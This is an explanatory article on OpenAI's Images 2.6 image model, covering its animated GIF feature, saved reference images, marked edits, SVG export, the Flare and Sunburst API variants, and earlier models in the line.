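# ChatGPT Images 2.6 and its animated GIFs

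## What did OpenAI release, and what came before it?

OpenAI, the American company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT, released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026. It is an image generation model, a program that produces a new picture from a written request (a prompt), sometimes with a photo attached. Most of the news coverage was about a new feature that lets users describe a scene or upload a photo and get back an animated GIF.

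A GIF is an image file that can hold several still pictures, called frames, and play them in a loop without sound. People send GIFs in group chats as reactions or jokes, usually picking ones that somebody else made. Oberoi (2026), in *ChatGPT finally adds the image tool the internet has been waiting for*, described getting his from Giphy and Tenor, two large online collections. He expected the new feature to let people make GIFs of themselves looking happy, angry or surprised.

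According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the model works in ChatGPT, through the API and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. People who build software need mock-ups of screens and other artwork as well as code. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, which covers an earlier model in the series, describes developers and designers making these in the same workspace they use for code and slides, on a single ChatGPT subscription.

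Other companies' software can use OpenAI's models through the API (application programming interface). A shopping site, for example, can send OpenAI a product photo and an instruction, receive the edited picture, and show it to a customer who never opens ChatGPT. The site's owner pays according to the number of tokens used. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. OpenAI converts images into tokens too, so a request with a photo attached costs more than the same request without it. The documentation for a model released in September, OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, describes a model that takes text and images, returns images, and is priced by the number of tokens.

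Developers who use the API can choose between two versions of the new model, the faster GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and the slower GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst. The choice depends largely on latency, the time between sending a request and receiving the image.

The release also added SVG export. Most image files store a colour for every point on a grid, so a small logo turns blurry when enlarged to fit a poster. An SVG file instead describes shapes, such as a circle of a given size and position or a line between two points, and the computer redraws them sharply at any size.

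The update brings few changes for people who only use ChatGPT. Graham Barlow, who tried it for TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.6 update can bring your photos to life*, counted two new features. These were GIFs and a persistent reference image, which the user uploads once and reuses across many edits. Barlow thought the reference image could prove more useful in the long run.

### Who can use it

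OpenAI said Images 2.6 was rolling out that day worldwide, on desktop, mobile and web, at every subscription tier, according to 新浪财经 (2026), the finance service of the Chinese portal Sina. Barlow wrote the next day that this included the Free tier. But the news site Decrypt reported on launch day that most users did not have GIFs yet. Oberoi wrote that same afternoon that GIF generation was "not out yet", though the article also said Images 2.6 was rolling out to all users.

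These reports are consistent if the model and the GIF feature are considered separately. "All tiers" describes who is eligible for the release, but not how soon each part reaches a given account. *챗GPT 이미지 2.6, 프롬프트 한 줄로 GIF 생성…전 요금제 대상이지만 순차 배포* (송, 2026) reported on November 6 that every plan qualifies but GIFs are arriving in stages. In a staged rollout, a company turns a feature on for some accounts first and adds others over time, so two people on the same plan can have different options in the same week.

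Barlow had made his cat GIF by November 5, so at least some people got the feature within a day. Engadget published a guide to it on November 15, *You can now generate and edit GIFs with ChatGPT* (Carson, 2026), so most users probably had it by then, though a how-to article is weak evidence of that.

It is less clear what free users get. OpenAI allows them unlimited everyday text chats, though it reserves the right to step in against abuse, and sets separate limits for image generation, file uploads, voice and data analysis. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, ChatGPT shows a notice when a user reaches a limit, saying when they can try again. Someone who runs out of images can still use the other tools, and upgrading to Plus, Pro or Business resets the count.

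In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that free users would get three images a day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's built-in image generator for ChatGPT is now available to free users*. He was talking about the first model in the current line, which OpenAI has replaced several times since, so his figure doesn't establish the limit for Images 2.6. The FAQ wording also dates from before the November release and doesn't make clear how a GIF, which contains many pictures, counts toward the cap.

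Besides a higher cap, some paid plans include "images with thinking", a mode in which the system reasons about the request, and can search the web, before it draws. Shortly before Images 2.6 came out, OpenAI's help page *Images in ChatGPT* listed this mode only on Plus, Pro and Business, and ordinary image creation on all tiers. OpenAI promised the mode "soon" for Enterprise and Edu, its plans for large organisations and for education. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's may also be able to control whether the teenager can create or edit images.

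### The models before it

OpenAI's older image models were called DALL·E. The current line began on March 25, 2025, when the company added image generation to GPT-4o, a model that already handled text in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a document about the model's safety, described the new approach as significantly more capable than DALL·E. It highlighted the ability to put text into pictures reliably, so that a user could ask for a street sign or a menu and be able to read it. The model could also transform existing pictures.

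The generator was so popular that OpenAI had trouble serving it. Paying subscribers got it first, and according to Engadget's report on the free version, Altman delayed the free tier because demand far exceeded the company's expectations. OpenAI has since retired its official DALL·E tool from ChatGPT and now sends people to ChatGPT Images.

In April 2025, OpenAI released the same technology to developers as gpt-image-1, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. Other companies could now build the generator into their own products. Ordinary users see the name "ChatGPT Images", while developers select "GPT-Image" in the API. The version numbers usually match.

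The next model, gpt-image-1.5, came out on December 16, 2025. Its main advance was in editing. OpenAI's *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025), the Japanese version of the launch post, promised that the model would change only what the user asked for and would keep lighting, composition and people's appearance consistent across edits. Users could, for example, try a new haircut on a photo of themselves. OpenAI also said that images arrived up to four times faster. Engadget's *ChatGPT image generation is now faster and better at following tweaks* welcomed the speed, since ChatGPT could be slow to produce images at busy times, especially for free users.

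OpenAI was hurrying partly because of competition. Google had been releasing image models under the name Nano Banana since September 2025, and OpenAI was in the middle of a "code red", an internal alarm over its rivals. Fortune (2025) judged that model quality still mattered but that the companies were increasingly competing to win over consumers.

Images 2.0 followed on April 21, 2026, and introduced the thinking mode. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the mode added reasoning before drawing, live web search, and the ability to make several images from one prompt. For example, if a user asks for a poster about this weekend's weather, an image model on its own can't access the forecast. With thinking switched on, the system can look up the forecast and plan the poster's contents before drawing it.

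The same release raised the maximum resolution to 2K (roughly 2,000 pixels across) and allowed more image shapes, according to 9to5Mac (2026). 9to5Mac also described text as a key weak point of the earlier ChatGPT image models, although OpenAI had claimed a year before that text was placed "reliably". Both are probably fair, since a model that can letter a shop sign may still fail on a page of small print, and OpenAI's card for 2.0 lists dense text among the improvements. The Next Web reported that within 12 hours of launch the model led every category of Image Arena, a public ranking of image models, with a score of 1,512. Google's Nano Banana 2 was second, 242 points behind.

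OpenAI released Images 2.5 on September 8, 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes sharper detail and better editing, but the most obvious new feature was Sketch, which lets users draw a rough outline in ChatGPT and have the model turn it into a finished picture. Users could also now comment directly on the part of an image they wanted to change, or share a prompt so that a friend could rerun it with their own photo. The release also gave developers the first versions of Flare and Sunburst. Before that, OpenAI had offered each new GPT-Image model in the API as a single general-purpose option.

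Images 2.6 arrived eight weeks later, whereas the two previous gaps between releases had each lasted more than four months. Barlow called the new version "only a 0.1 upgrade", which seems about right for still pictures, but it can now also make animated GIFs.

### How much people use it

When OpenAI launched Images 2.5 in September, it reported more than 3 billion images a week. In its November post, it reported 4 billion, a rise of up to a third in two months.

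Both figures come from OpenAI. The September figure covered ChatGPT Images and the GPT-Image models in the API, while the November figure covered ChatGPT, Codex and the API. If OpenAI left images made in Codex out of the first count, some of the growth comes from the wider count. Both figures count images, not people or requests, and a single prompt in thinking mode can produce several images.

GIFs can't have caused the increase, because OpenAI published the 4 billion figure on the day it announced them. Oberoi expected GIFs and faster generation together to raise the number further.

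### What OpenAI has disclosed about how the models work

OpenAI has published less about the design of these models as the line has gone on. It was fairly open about the first one. The company described GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, which means that the model builds an image piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the prompt and on all the pieces already made. Language models write in the same way, one token after another. If x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the pieces of the image, the model works out the probability of the whole as a product:

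p(image | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | x₁, prompt) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, prompt) × …

The main alternative is diffusion, the method behind DALL·E's later versions. A diffusion model starts with random noise across the whole picture and removes a little of it at each step until an image appears. It works on every part of the picture at once, while an autoregressive model finishes one part before starting the next. A hybrid model can combine the two methods.

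OpenAI also said in 2025 that it had built image generation into GPT-4o rather than attaching it as a separate program. The company said this let the model use everything it had learned to make images. For example, a user could ask for a diagram of a chemical reaction without describing what the reaction looks like.

OpenAI stopped explaining how its image models work when it released Images 2.0. The Next Web reported that the company declined to say whether that model was autoregressive, diffusion-based or a hybrid. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data in general terms: public material from the internet, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate, all filtered to reduce personal information and harmful content. The card also describes how a language model checks each request against OpenAI's rules before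 the request goes to the image model, but it doesn't describe how the image model turns a request into a picture.

Images 2.6 has a new system card. On its *Deployment safety* page, OpenAI lists the card's contents as model capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance (records of where a picture came from). The list doesn't include architecture, and the autoregressive label from 2025 may or may not still apply.

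## How does Images 2.6 make and edit a GIF?

Mstimaj's *How to make a GIF in ChatGPT* explains that including the word "GIF" in a request produces a moving picture instead of a still. "Make a GIF of a cat dancing" is detailed enough, according to gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT will now make you animated GIFs* (2026). The model draws several frames, and software joins them into one looping file. The user can then change the speed, edit individual frames and share the GIF.

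OpenAI has published exact settings for developers who make GIFs through the API. Much of what outsiders know about the ChatGPT version comes from journalists and testers, some of whom wrote about it before they had access to it.

### Starting from words, a photo or a sketch

In its launch post, OpenAI suggested animating a brand's mascot or turning a product photo into a loop. For example, a café could upload a photo of a cup of coffee and ask for steam to rise from it.

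Images 2.6 can also animate drawings. In one of OpenAI's launch examples, the model turned an owl hand-drawn on lined paper into a moving character. The owl may have been uploaded as an ordinary photo, but ChatGPT's mobile app also has the Sketch tool, which arrived with Images 2.5. According to OpenAI's help page from September, the user types @ in the message box, selects Sketch, draws, and adds written instructions about the subject, colours or style. That page describes still pictures, since GIFs came two months later.

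A prompt for a GIF has to describe a change as well as a scene. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, recommends describing the subject, the motion and the desired loop. Two of the launch examples, from the AI art tools company OpenArt, show a cartoon office worker crying as share prices fall and a character celebrating as they rise. *GPT Images 2.6 突然发布，蓝色大肥鱼实现 GIF 表情包自由* (mochongyu, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr, reported that the prompts for these GIFs covered the character's design, a fixed camera, the number of frames, and how the end should lead back into the beginning. A shorter prompt leaves more of these choices to the model.

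Developers make some of the same choices with settings. They set the output format to GIF and choose the number of frames and how long each one stays on screen. They can also send still pictures as references to show the model what a character looks like. Both Flare and Sunburst can do this.

People made GIFs with ChatGPT before Images 2.6, but they had to assemble the frames themselves. *Creating Animated GIFs/WebPs Using ChatGPT*, a tutorial on OpenAI's community forum, tells readers to ask for five or ten separate pictures, each slightly further along than the last, as in stop-motion film. It warns that ChatGPT will generally produce only one at a time. The user then needed another program to join the pictures. Oberoi described a later version in which ChatGPT only simulated movement by placing two slightly different frames side by side.

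### Does the model draw the frames together?

OpenAI hasn't said whether the model draws all the frames at once or one after another. If it draws them one after another, it would have to reproduce the same character each time. It could instead draw every pose in one large picture, which software could then cut into frames. Video game artists have long stored animations this way, in images called sprite sheets.

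OpenAI's settings for developers suggest that Images 2.6 uses the second method. All the frames share one pixel limit, so OpenAI tells developers whose request is too big to reduce the number of frames, the size of each frame, or the number of animations, as one would expect if the frames had to fit on one sheet. The default of nine frames and the maximum of sixteen would fill a three-by-three and a four-by-four grid. The API also can't send parts of a GIF while the model is working on it, though it can send parts of a still image. If the model finished one frame before starting the next, it would be fairly natural to send each frame when it was ready.

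None of this is conclusive. OpenAI may have set the budget only to limit how much computing one request uses. Developers can also ask for seven or eleven frames, which would leave gaps in a square grid. Artlist, which resells the model, charges for GIFs by the frame, but it could do that no matter how the model draws them.

The timing also doesn't show whether Images 2.6 makes nine images in a row or a single picture, because either could take about a minute. One of mochongyu's test GIFs took about 66 seconds. OpenAI says that Flare can make a single low-quality image in as little as six seconds, so nine in a row would take at least 54 seconds. OpenAI also warns that a complex prompt for a single picture can take up to two minutes.

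Drawing the frames together seems more likely, mainly because of the shared budget. It would also help the model keep a character looking the same, because all the poses would be part of one picture.

### How the file stores time and colour

Each frame in a GIF file has a delay that sets how long the viewing software shows it, and the file can also contain an instruction to loop the animation.

The GIF format counts delays in hundredths of a second, so a frame can last 0.10 or 0.11 seconds, but not 0.105. This is probably why OpenAI's API accepts a duration in milliseconds (thousandths of a second) and rounds it to a multiple of ten. The shortest duration OpenAI allows is 20 milliseconds. A lower limit would help little, because many web browsers treat a delay of 10 milliseconds as an error and show the frame for 100 milliseconds instead.

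If every frame has the same delay, the length of one loop is:

length = number of frames × delay ÷ playback speed

Twelve frames at 0.10 seconds each last 1.2 seconds, or 0.6 seconds at double speed. With OpenAI's default settings of nine frames at 0.20 seconds each, a loop lasts 1.8 seconds. OpenAI illustrates these defaults with a monkey and a lantern, and the monkey is back in its starting pose when the loop ends.

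The default speed is five frames a second, whereas cinema films usually have 24, so the GIF will look more like a flipbook than a film. A developer can make the movement smoother by shortening the delay between frames, but this also makes the GIF shorter. At 0.04 seconds per frame, which is close to the speed of film, the maximum of sixteen frames lasts only 0.64 seconds.

The GIF format restricts colour more than timing. Each frame uses a table of at most 256 colours, which can be its own or shared with other frames. For each pixel, the file stores a one-byte number from 0 to 255 that gives a position in the table, rather than the full colour.

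A frame of 400 by 400 pixels has 160,000 pixels, so at one byte per pixel it needs 160,000 bytes. Twelve such frames need 1.92 MB before compression. The color tables add very little, since a full one takes 768 bytes. If the file stored the red, green and blue values of every pixel instead, the same frames would need three times as much, 5.76 MB.

GIF compression works by finding repeated sequences of numbers. A cartoon with a plain blue background has long runs of the same number, so it shrinks a lot. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually differ slightly, so the file stays large.

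Photographs also lose more from the limit of 256 colours. A photo of a face or an evening sky can contain thousands of shades. The GIF software has to pick 256 and replace each remaining shade with one of them, which can turn a smooth sky into visible stripes. It can hide the stripes by dithering, which mixes dots of two colours so that the eye blends them, but this makes the picture look grainy and breaks up the repeated sequences that compression relies on.

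So a cartoon cat will usually make a cleaner, smaller GIF than a photo of a real cat. Developers can't do much about this in the API, because it returns a finished GIF and doesn't let them adjust the compression or get the frames in full colour.

gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT can now turn text prompts and photos into animated GIFs* (2026), a summary of a report by the technology site The Decoder, mentions the restricted colours and the large files as drawbacks of the format. It still considers GIF a practical choice, because browsers and messaging apps play GIFs automatically and the recipient doesn't need a video player.

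### Changing the speed or a single frame

ChatGPT lets users play a GIF at anything from half to double speed, according to Oberoi, who was describing an example others had shared. The model doesn't have to draw anything new for this. A frame that lasts 0.20 seconds at normal speed lasts 0.40 seconds at half speed and 0.10 seconds at double speed.

It isn't clear whether ChatGPT saves the new speed in the file or only changes how the GIF plays on the user's screen. If it only changes playback, anyone who receives the GIF will see it at the original speed.

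Users can also edit individual frames, according to both Oberoi and the summary of The Decoder's report. The earlier gen-ai.news article is a little less definite. Its summary mentions frame-by-frame editing, but its main text only describes viewing the animation frame by frame. All three appeared on launch day.

If one frame of a GIF is wrong, such as one where a waving hand has six fingers, the user can fix that frame and keep the rest. Alongside the new tools, Oberoi saw the usual ones for still pictures, including a box for describing an edit and options to resize the picture or remove something from it.

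Those tools may cause more trouble in a GIF than in a still. OpenAI warned in September that edits can extend beyond the area a user selects. Viewers may not notice that the curtain behind a hand is slightly darker in a still picture, but in a GIF the curtain would darken for a fifth of a second on every loop, because the other frames would be unchanged.

OpenAI's developer guide doesn't list a setting for changing one frame. A developer could extract the frame with other software, send it to the API as a still picture, and put the edited version back. The new frame would have to match the ones on either side.

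The user can share the finished GIF without leaving ChatGPT. For still pictures, the app has buttons to copy the image, save it to the device, or send it to another app. ChatGPT also keeps the images it makes in a library, so users can find and resend old ones. Carson recommended the GIF feature to people tired of familiar GIFs such as Homer Simpson backing into the hedges.

### Why it is hard to keep the frames consistent

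The main difficulty is frame consistency, which means keeping a subject's appearance the same from one frame to the next. If a cat's ears are slightly longer in one drawing than in another, people rarely notice when they look at the drawings separately, but the ears seem to grow when the drawings appear in the same place a fifth of a second apart.

The model therefore has to change the parts that should move, such as a paw, while keeping everything else the same, including the pattern of the fur and the wall behind the cat. Image models have historically struggled to do both. According to the summary of The Decoder's report, diffusion models in particular struggle because they make each picture somewhat independently of the others. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether Images 2.6 uses diffusion, so that explanation may not apply to it.

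A longer GIF gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A nine-frame loop has nine transitions, including the one from the last frame back to the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each transition right 95% of the time and that its mistakes are independent. It would then make a flawless nine-frame loop 63% of the time (0.95⁹) and a flawless sixteen-frame loop 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶).

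Viewers are likely to notice a changing face first. The eyes move apart or the nose gets longer, and by the end of the loop the character looks like a similar but different person. Small errors matter more in a face than in a tree or a cloud because people are especially good at recognising faces.

Flicker comes from small differences between frames in parts of the image that should stay still. The background gets lighter and darker, or a texture seems to crawl across it. The software can cause this as well as the model. If it picks a separate table of 256 colours for each frame, one shade of grey can become two slightly different greys in neighbouring frames, and a grey wall will flicker even if the model drew it identically in both.

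The third common fault is a jump when the loop restarts, because the last frame doesn't lead back to the first, even though each frame may follow well from the one before. Artlist advises its customers to describe the motion across the frames, such as a cup that fills from empty to full before steam rises from it. The movement is clear, but the full cup will suddenly be empty when the loop restarts. Following OpenAI's advice to describe the loop as well avoids this problem. The user could ask for somebody to drink from the cup until it is empty, or for a cup that stays full and only steams.

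OpenAI acknowledges that its image models may "occasionally struggle" to keep recurring characters consistent across separate requests. If someone makes a set of reaction GIFs one at a time, the character may look different from one GIF to the next, even if it looks right within each. Artlist points out that repeating a prompt won't reproduce the same picture, so it is safer to edit a good result than to start again.

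### How long and how large can a GIF be?

The limits depend on where somebody uses the model. Artlist's page, which it updated on November 8, sets lower limits than OpenAI's own guide:

| | OpenAI's API | Artlist |
|---|---|---|
| Number of frames | 2 to 16 (9 by default) | 2 to 12 |
| Time per frame | 0.02 to 2 seconds (0.20 by default) | 0.02 to 2 seconds |
| Frame size | Width and height in multiples of 16 pixels, within a shared pixel budget | Up to 400 pixels |
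| Starting material | A prompt, with or without still pictures | A prompt only |

The twelve-frame limit is therefore Artlist's own. Its page is also inconsistent about whether a GIF can be made from existing material. It describes GIFs as "prompt-only" but lists a price for GIFs made by editing.

The longest possible loop is 32 seconds through the API (sixteen frames of two seconds each) and 24 seconds on Artlist, but a GIF that holds each frame for two seconds looks like a slideshow.

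OpenAI doesn't give a single maximum size for a GIF frame. It allows still pictures up to 8,294,400 pixels. If the same limit applied to all the frames of a GIF together, nine square frames could each be 960 pixels wide, and sixteen could each be 720. The actual limit for GIFs may be smaller, but this calculation suggests that the reseller Artlist also chose its 400-pixel size itself, perhaps to keep files small. Artlist recommends its GIFs for stickers and small loops.

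Another limitation for stickers, according to Artlist, is that Images 2.6 always draws an opaque background, so a cartoon cat has a coloured rectangle around it. The GIF format can mark one colour as transparent, but OpenAI's guide offers transparent backgrounds only for PNG and WebP, which the API uses for still pictures.

The six frames in mochongyu's report aren't a limit either. The reviewer asked for six-frame loops in at least one test, and OpenArt's launch examples also used six frames. At the default delay, six frames last 1.2 seconds, long enough for a wave or a sneeze.

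It is unclear whether ChatGPT has the same limits as the API. OpenAI's figures are for developers, and a company can set lower limits in its own app, as Artlist has done. ChatGPT might also choose the number of frames when the user doesn't specify one. The six-frame results are compatible with a maximum of sixteen, twelve, or even six.

### What testers got

For TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here*, Graham Barlow uploaded a photo of his cat, Chester, and typed what he called a fairly simple request for something with a Halloween theme, and ChatGPT made a GIF. A pet is a demanding subject because fur contains many similar shades, which the GIF format handles badly, and an owner will quickly notice if the markings are wrong.

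The tests by mochongyu were more varied, and the hardest was a cartoon apprentice wizard. In six frames, the wizard had to wave a wand, lose control of the spell, get a face full of soot, shake it off and return to the starting pose. The face had to change and then change back, so the model couldn't succeed by copying it from frame to frame. The reviewer found that the GIF showed the sequence fairly completely.

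Another test started from a black-and-white line drawing of a bird. The model kept the line style and added only pink cheeks. The bird blinked and hopped while hearts floated out. This was the GIF that took 66 seconds.

The third was a ginger cat kneading dough in a bakery. It sneezed, got dough on its nose and licked it off, again in six frames. According to mochongyu, the model "basically" reproduced these actions and kept the style and background fairly uniform. That wording allows for small faults, but mochongyu didn't name any.

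The reviewer also made reaction GIFs of a fat blue fish, a character then popular online and associated with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The fish was shocked in one GIF, gave a thumbs up in another, and ate rice in a third. Many people will probably use the feature in a similar way, with one character and a different emotion for each message.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a handful of GIFs. The review doesn't report how many attempts each one took, so we can't tell how often the model fails. The GIFs also showed cartoons, whose bold outlines and flat colours survive the reduction to 256 colours. Viewers are also less likely to notice a small change in a cartoon cat than in a photo of a friend. A better test would be to make many GIFs from photos of people and count how often the face changes.

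mochongyu thinks the model is currently best suited to short loops with small movements. Town, a start-up that makes an AI office assistant, has already used Images 2.6 this way to animate its character Monty, who moves about above the text box while users wait for a reply.

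## How do reference images, marked edits and SVG export work?

Suppose a juice bar has a mascot called Pip, a round orange in a navy hat. The owner wants to put Pip on posters and a large shop sign, and to change the hat to green. The owner could save a reference image to use Pip in any conversation, and mark the hat to show the model what to change. The sign maker would probably want the result as an SVG.

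### Saving a picture for later

Without a saved reference, the owner attaches a picture of Pip to a conversation and describes the poster. To make a menu in a new conversation the following week, the owner has to find the file and attach it again.

*How to save your logo in ChatGPT so every graphic matches* (Komando, 2026) describes a setup of about a minute that lets ChatGPT find a photo by its name. The owner could save the mascot as "Pip" and later write "Put Pip on a poster for our summer sale" without attaching anything.

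Earlier versions of this idea used people's photos of themselves. In April, the phone news site Android Authority (2026) reported that ChatGPT might soon let users store a photo of themselves so they could join image trends more quickly. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a shopping version arrived on October 1. A user who presses "Try on" next to a piece of clothing takes or uploads a selfie, and ChatGPT keeps the photo for the next item. The feature Barlow described in November is more general, since people can reuse the picture across many kinds of edit.

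Saving a picture of Pip probably doesn't change the model. The simplest way to build the feature would be for ChatGPT to attach the saved picture to each new request, as the user would by hand. If so, a saved reference should give about the same likeness as a fresh upload. Komando still tells readers to check their graphics before printing them. Lettering and exact brand colours seem the most important to check, because the model redraws the logo each time.

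A saved reference can also help with accuracy by giving every new picture the same starting point. Suppose the model makes Pip's hat 1% wider each time it draws him. If the owner always starts from the latest picture, the hat will be 22% wider after twenty pictures (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22). Starting from the saved original each time keeps the hat from ever being more than 1% too wide. OpenAI said in September that Images 2.5 already kept earlier changes more stable over a long series of edits, but small errors still have more chances to build up as the series gets longer.

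Developers can do something similar through the API. According to OpenAI, they can upload a picture once and refer to it by a file ID instead of sending it with every request. They can also combine several references. Artlist accepts up to 16 in one edit and advises customers to say what each one is for, so the owner could take Pip from one picture and the shopfront from another.

### Deleting a reference, and what OpenAI keeps

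Users can replace or delete a try-on selfie in ChatGPT's settings, under Personalization and then Reference photos. It would make sense for other saved references to be there too, but OpenAI's instructions for this mention only selfies, and OpenAI wrote them a month before Images 2.6 came out.

Deleting a reference image may not delete the pictures made from it. OpenAI says that to remove a finished picture from ChatGPT's image library, the user has to delete the conversation that produced it. So someone who wants to remove all trace of a selfie should probably delete the saved photo and every conversation in which they used it.

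OpenAI's October announcement didn't specify how long the company keeps reference photos, including photos of people's faces, after users delete them. OpenAI promises to delete cleared chats from its systems within 30 days, except those it has already separated from the user's identity or must keep for security or legal reasons. The same rule may apply to reference photos.

OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. It says these providers must keep the content confidential, and that OpenAI doesn't share chats for marketing or advertising. ChatGPT has a model-improvement setting, but it may or may not cover training future models on saved reference photos.

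These controls belong to the account holder, who isn't always the person in the photo. If somebody saves a picture of a friend, the friend can't see it in their own settings or delete it, though OpenAI's safety rules limit what the account holder can make with it. Before a teenager uploads something, ChatGPT may show a reminder that discourages sharing sensitive personal information.

### Marking the part to change

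The owner could change Pip's hat by typing "make the hat green", which should be enough if the picture contains only one hat. If Pip is in a crowd of fruit wearing hats, the owner would have to write something like "the hat on the third orange from the left, in the back row", and the model might still change the wrong hat.

An easier way to change the hat is to point to it. In ChatGPT's editor, the user chooses Select, highlights the hat and describes the change. On a phone, a slider resizes the selection tool. With the comment tool from Images 2.5, the user clicks on an object and attaches an instruction such as "remove this" or "change this to blue", according to the business technology site i-SCOOP. ChatGPT saves each edit as a separate version, so the owner can go back if the green hat looks wrong.

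Images 2.6 brought markup to the API, where both Flare and Sunburst support it. A company that prints mugs could now let customers circle part of a design on its website and say what they want there. Artlist did not yet offer this when it updated its page four days after the launch, so its customers still had to describe the area in words. Artlist recommends that they also name what should stay the same, for example by asking the model to keep the background and lighting and replace only a label.

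A mask is a stricter way to choose an area. It is a second image, the same size as the first, that labels every pixel as either open to change or protected. The software can then combine the old picture with the model's new one, pixel by pixel:

result = m × new + (1 − m) × old

Here m is 1 inside the chosen area and 0 outside it. Wherever m is 0, the result equals the old picture, so Pip's face can't change when the model draws a new hat.

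Markup shows the model where to work but doesn't guarantee that the edit will stay within that area. Edits in ChatGPT can also affect other parts of the image. OpenAI suggests that developers use a low complexity setting for focused edits, because more planning can introduce unwanted changes.

But a strict mask can spoil an edit. If the new hat is taller than the old one, the mask cuts off its top. A wider brim should cast a wider shadow on Pip's face, but the face is outside the mask, so it keeps the old shadow. With markup, the model can redraw the shadow to match. Some image models treat a mask only as guidance, and then it works much like markup.

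A developer who wants both can let the model edit the picture freely, then copy only the hat and its shadow back into the original. This works as long as the model has left Pip in the same place, because a shift of even a few pixels will leave a visible seam.

For the juice bar, markup is probably good enough, since the owner can check the result and try again. The owner should then replace the saved reference with the new picture, or the next poster may show Pip in his navy hat.

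### How an SVG describes a picture

If the juice bar's sign is three metres wide and the picture of Pip is 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel will be three millimetres across, and the edge of the hat will look rough from close up.

An SVG of Pip could consist of a few lines of text:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <rect width="100" height="100" fill="white"/>
  <circle cx="50" cy="60" r="30" fill="orange"/>
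  <circle cx="40" cy="58" r="3" fill="black"/>
  <circle cx="60" cy="58" r="3" fill="black"/>
  <rect x="25" y="30" width="50" height="6" fill="navy"/>
  <rect x="35" y="10" width="30" height="20" fill="navy"/>
</svg>
```

The first line sets up a drawing area 100 units wide and 100 high. In a separate SVG file, this line also needs a short label to identify the format. The next line paints a white background. The large circle is Pip's body, centred 50 units from the left and 60 from the top. The two small circles are his eyes, and the last two rectangles are the brim and the top of the hat. The computer draws the shapes in order, so the brim covers the top of the orange.

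The units have no fixed size. On the three-metre sign, each unit is three centimetres, so Pip's body has a radius of 90 centimetres. The computer calculates the body's edge from the equation of a circle, (x − 50)² + (y − 60)² = 30², as finely as the printer allows, so the edge is as sharp on the sign as on a business card.

An SVG is also easy to edit precisely. To make the hat green, the owner can replace "navy" with "green" in two places, and nothing else in the picture will change.

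SVG doesn't suit photographs. An orange's skin, for example, has tiny pits and highlights, and its colour varies almost everywhere. An SVG can describe a smooth fade between two colours, but it would need thousands of small shapes to copy the peel faithfully, and the file could easily be larger than the photo. With fewer shapes, the orange would start to look like a cartoon. Artlist reports that detailed scenes come out simplified and can take several minutes. It recommends SVG for logos, icons and simple illustrations, and suggests asking for flat shapes and a small number of colours.

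SVGs have the same opaque background as GIFs, according to Artlist, but it can be easier to remove. In Pip's file, the background is the first rectangle, so a designer can remove it by deleting that line of code. This would take more work if the model had also used white shapes to fill gaps in the drawing, such as the hole in the handle of a cup.

### Does the model write the shapes itself?

Images 2.6 could make an SVG in two obvious ways. A model could write the list of shapes directly, much as a language model writes computer code. Or the image model could draw an ordinary picture, and other software could trace each patch of colour as a shape. It isn't clear which method OpenAI uses.

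Some details on Artlist's page fit tracing. An SVG there costs the same number of credits as a small ordinary picture at each quality setting, which might be because the model has to draw that picture first. Tracing would also explain the opaque background, since the software would copy whatever background the model had drawn. But tracing usually takes seconds, so the waits of several minutes fit better with a model writing out a long list of shapes. None of this is strong evidence, because Artlist sets its own prices and a detailed picture can be slow to draw anyway.

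Anyone with API access could learn more by opening a few of the files in a text editor. If the model wrote the shapes, a simple logo would probably contain circles and rectangles with round numbers, like the example above. Tracing software usually produces long outlines of many points with coordinates such as 41.37. Designers would notice the difference because one circle is much easier to adjust than an outline with sixty points.

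### Can Pip become an SVG?

SVG export seems to be available only through the API. OpenAI's developer guide lists it there for both Flare and Sunburst, and it wasn't one of the two new features Barlow found in ChatGPT. People who don't write software can still use it through a service such as Artlist. They can also ask ChatGPT to write SVG code as text, which may be enough for a logo as simple as Pip, though the logo would then come from the language model instead of Images 2.6.

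This makes the last step awkward for the juice bar. The saved reference and the picture with the green hat are both in ChatGPT, but Artlist is a different product and makes SVGs only from a written prompt. The owner would have to describe Pip in words, for example as "a flat logo of a round orange with two black eyes and a green hat". The result would be a new drawing that resembles Pip, perhaps with a different hat or eyes that are closer together.

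OpenAI's API may be more flexible, as it is with GIFs. If it accepts a picture as the starting point for an SVG, a developer could send it the finished Pip. Otherwise, the safest choice for the sign would be to download the picture from ChatGPT and trace it in a design program, which would follow the outlines the owner had already approved.

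## How do Flare and Sunburst differ, and what do they cost?

Flare and Sunburst cost the same per token, so developers are mostly choosing between speed and precision.

### What each model is for

OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes Flare as the smaller model and Sunburst as the "base model". A smaller model generally does less computation per image, so it finishes sooner.

For new projects, OpenAI recommends Flare if response time matters most, and Sunburst if the picture has demanding requirements for detail, layout or accurate editing. A sticker app whose users are waiting would probably start with Flare. A furniture maker that needs the same chair, with the same number of slats, in every catalogue picture would start with Sunburst.

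Developers who are happy with GPT-Image-2, the API version of Images 2.0, should also try Flare first. Those who found it too weak for a complex task should try Sunburst. If Sunburst works, OpenAI suggests running the same prompts through Flare to see whether the faster model is good enough.

Artlist recommends that its customers try out ideas on Flare at medium quality, then rerun the best prompt on Sunburst at high quality. Having Sunburst edit the Flare picture should preserve more of it than rerunning the prompt.

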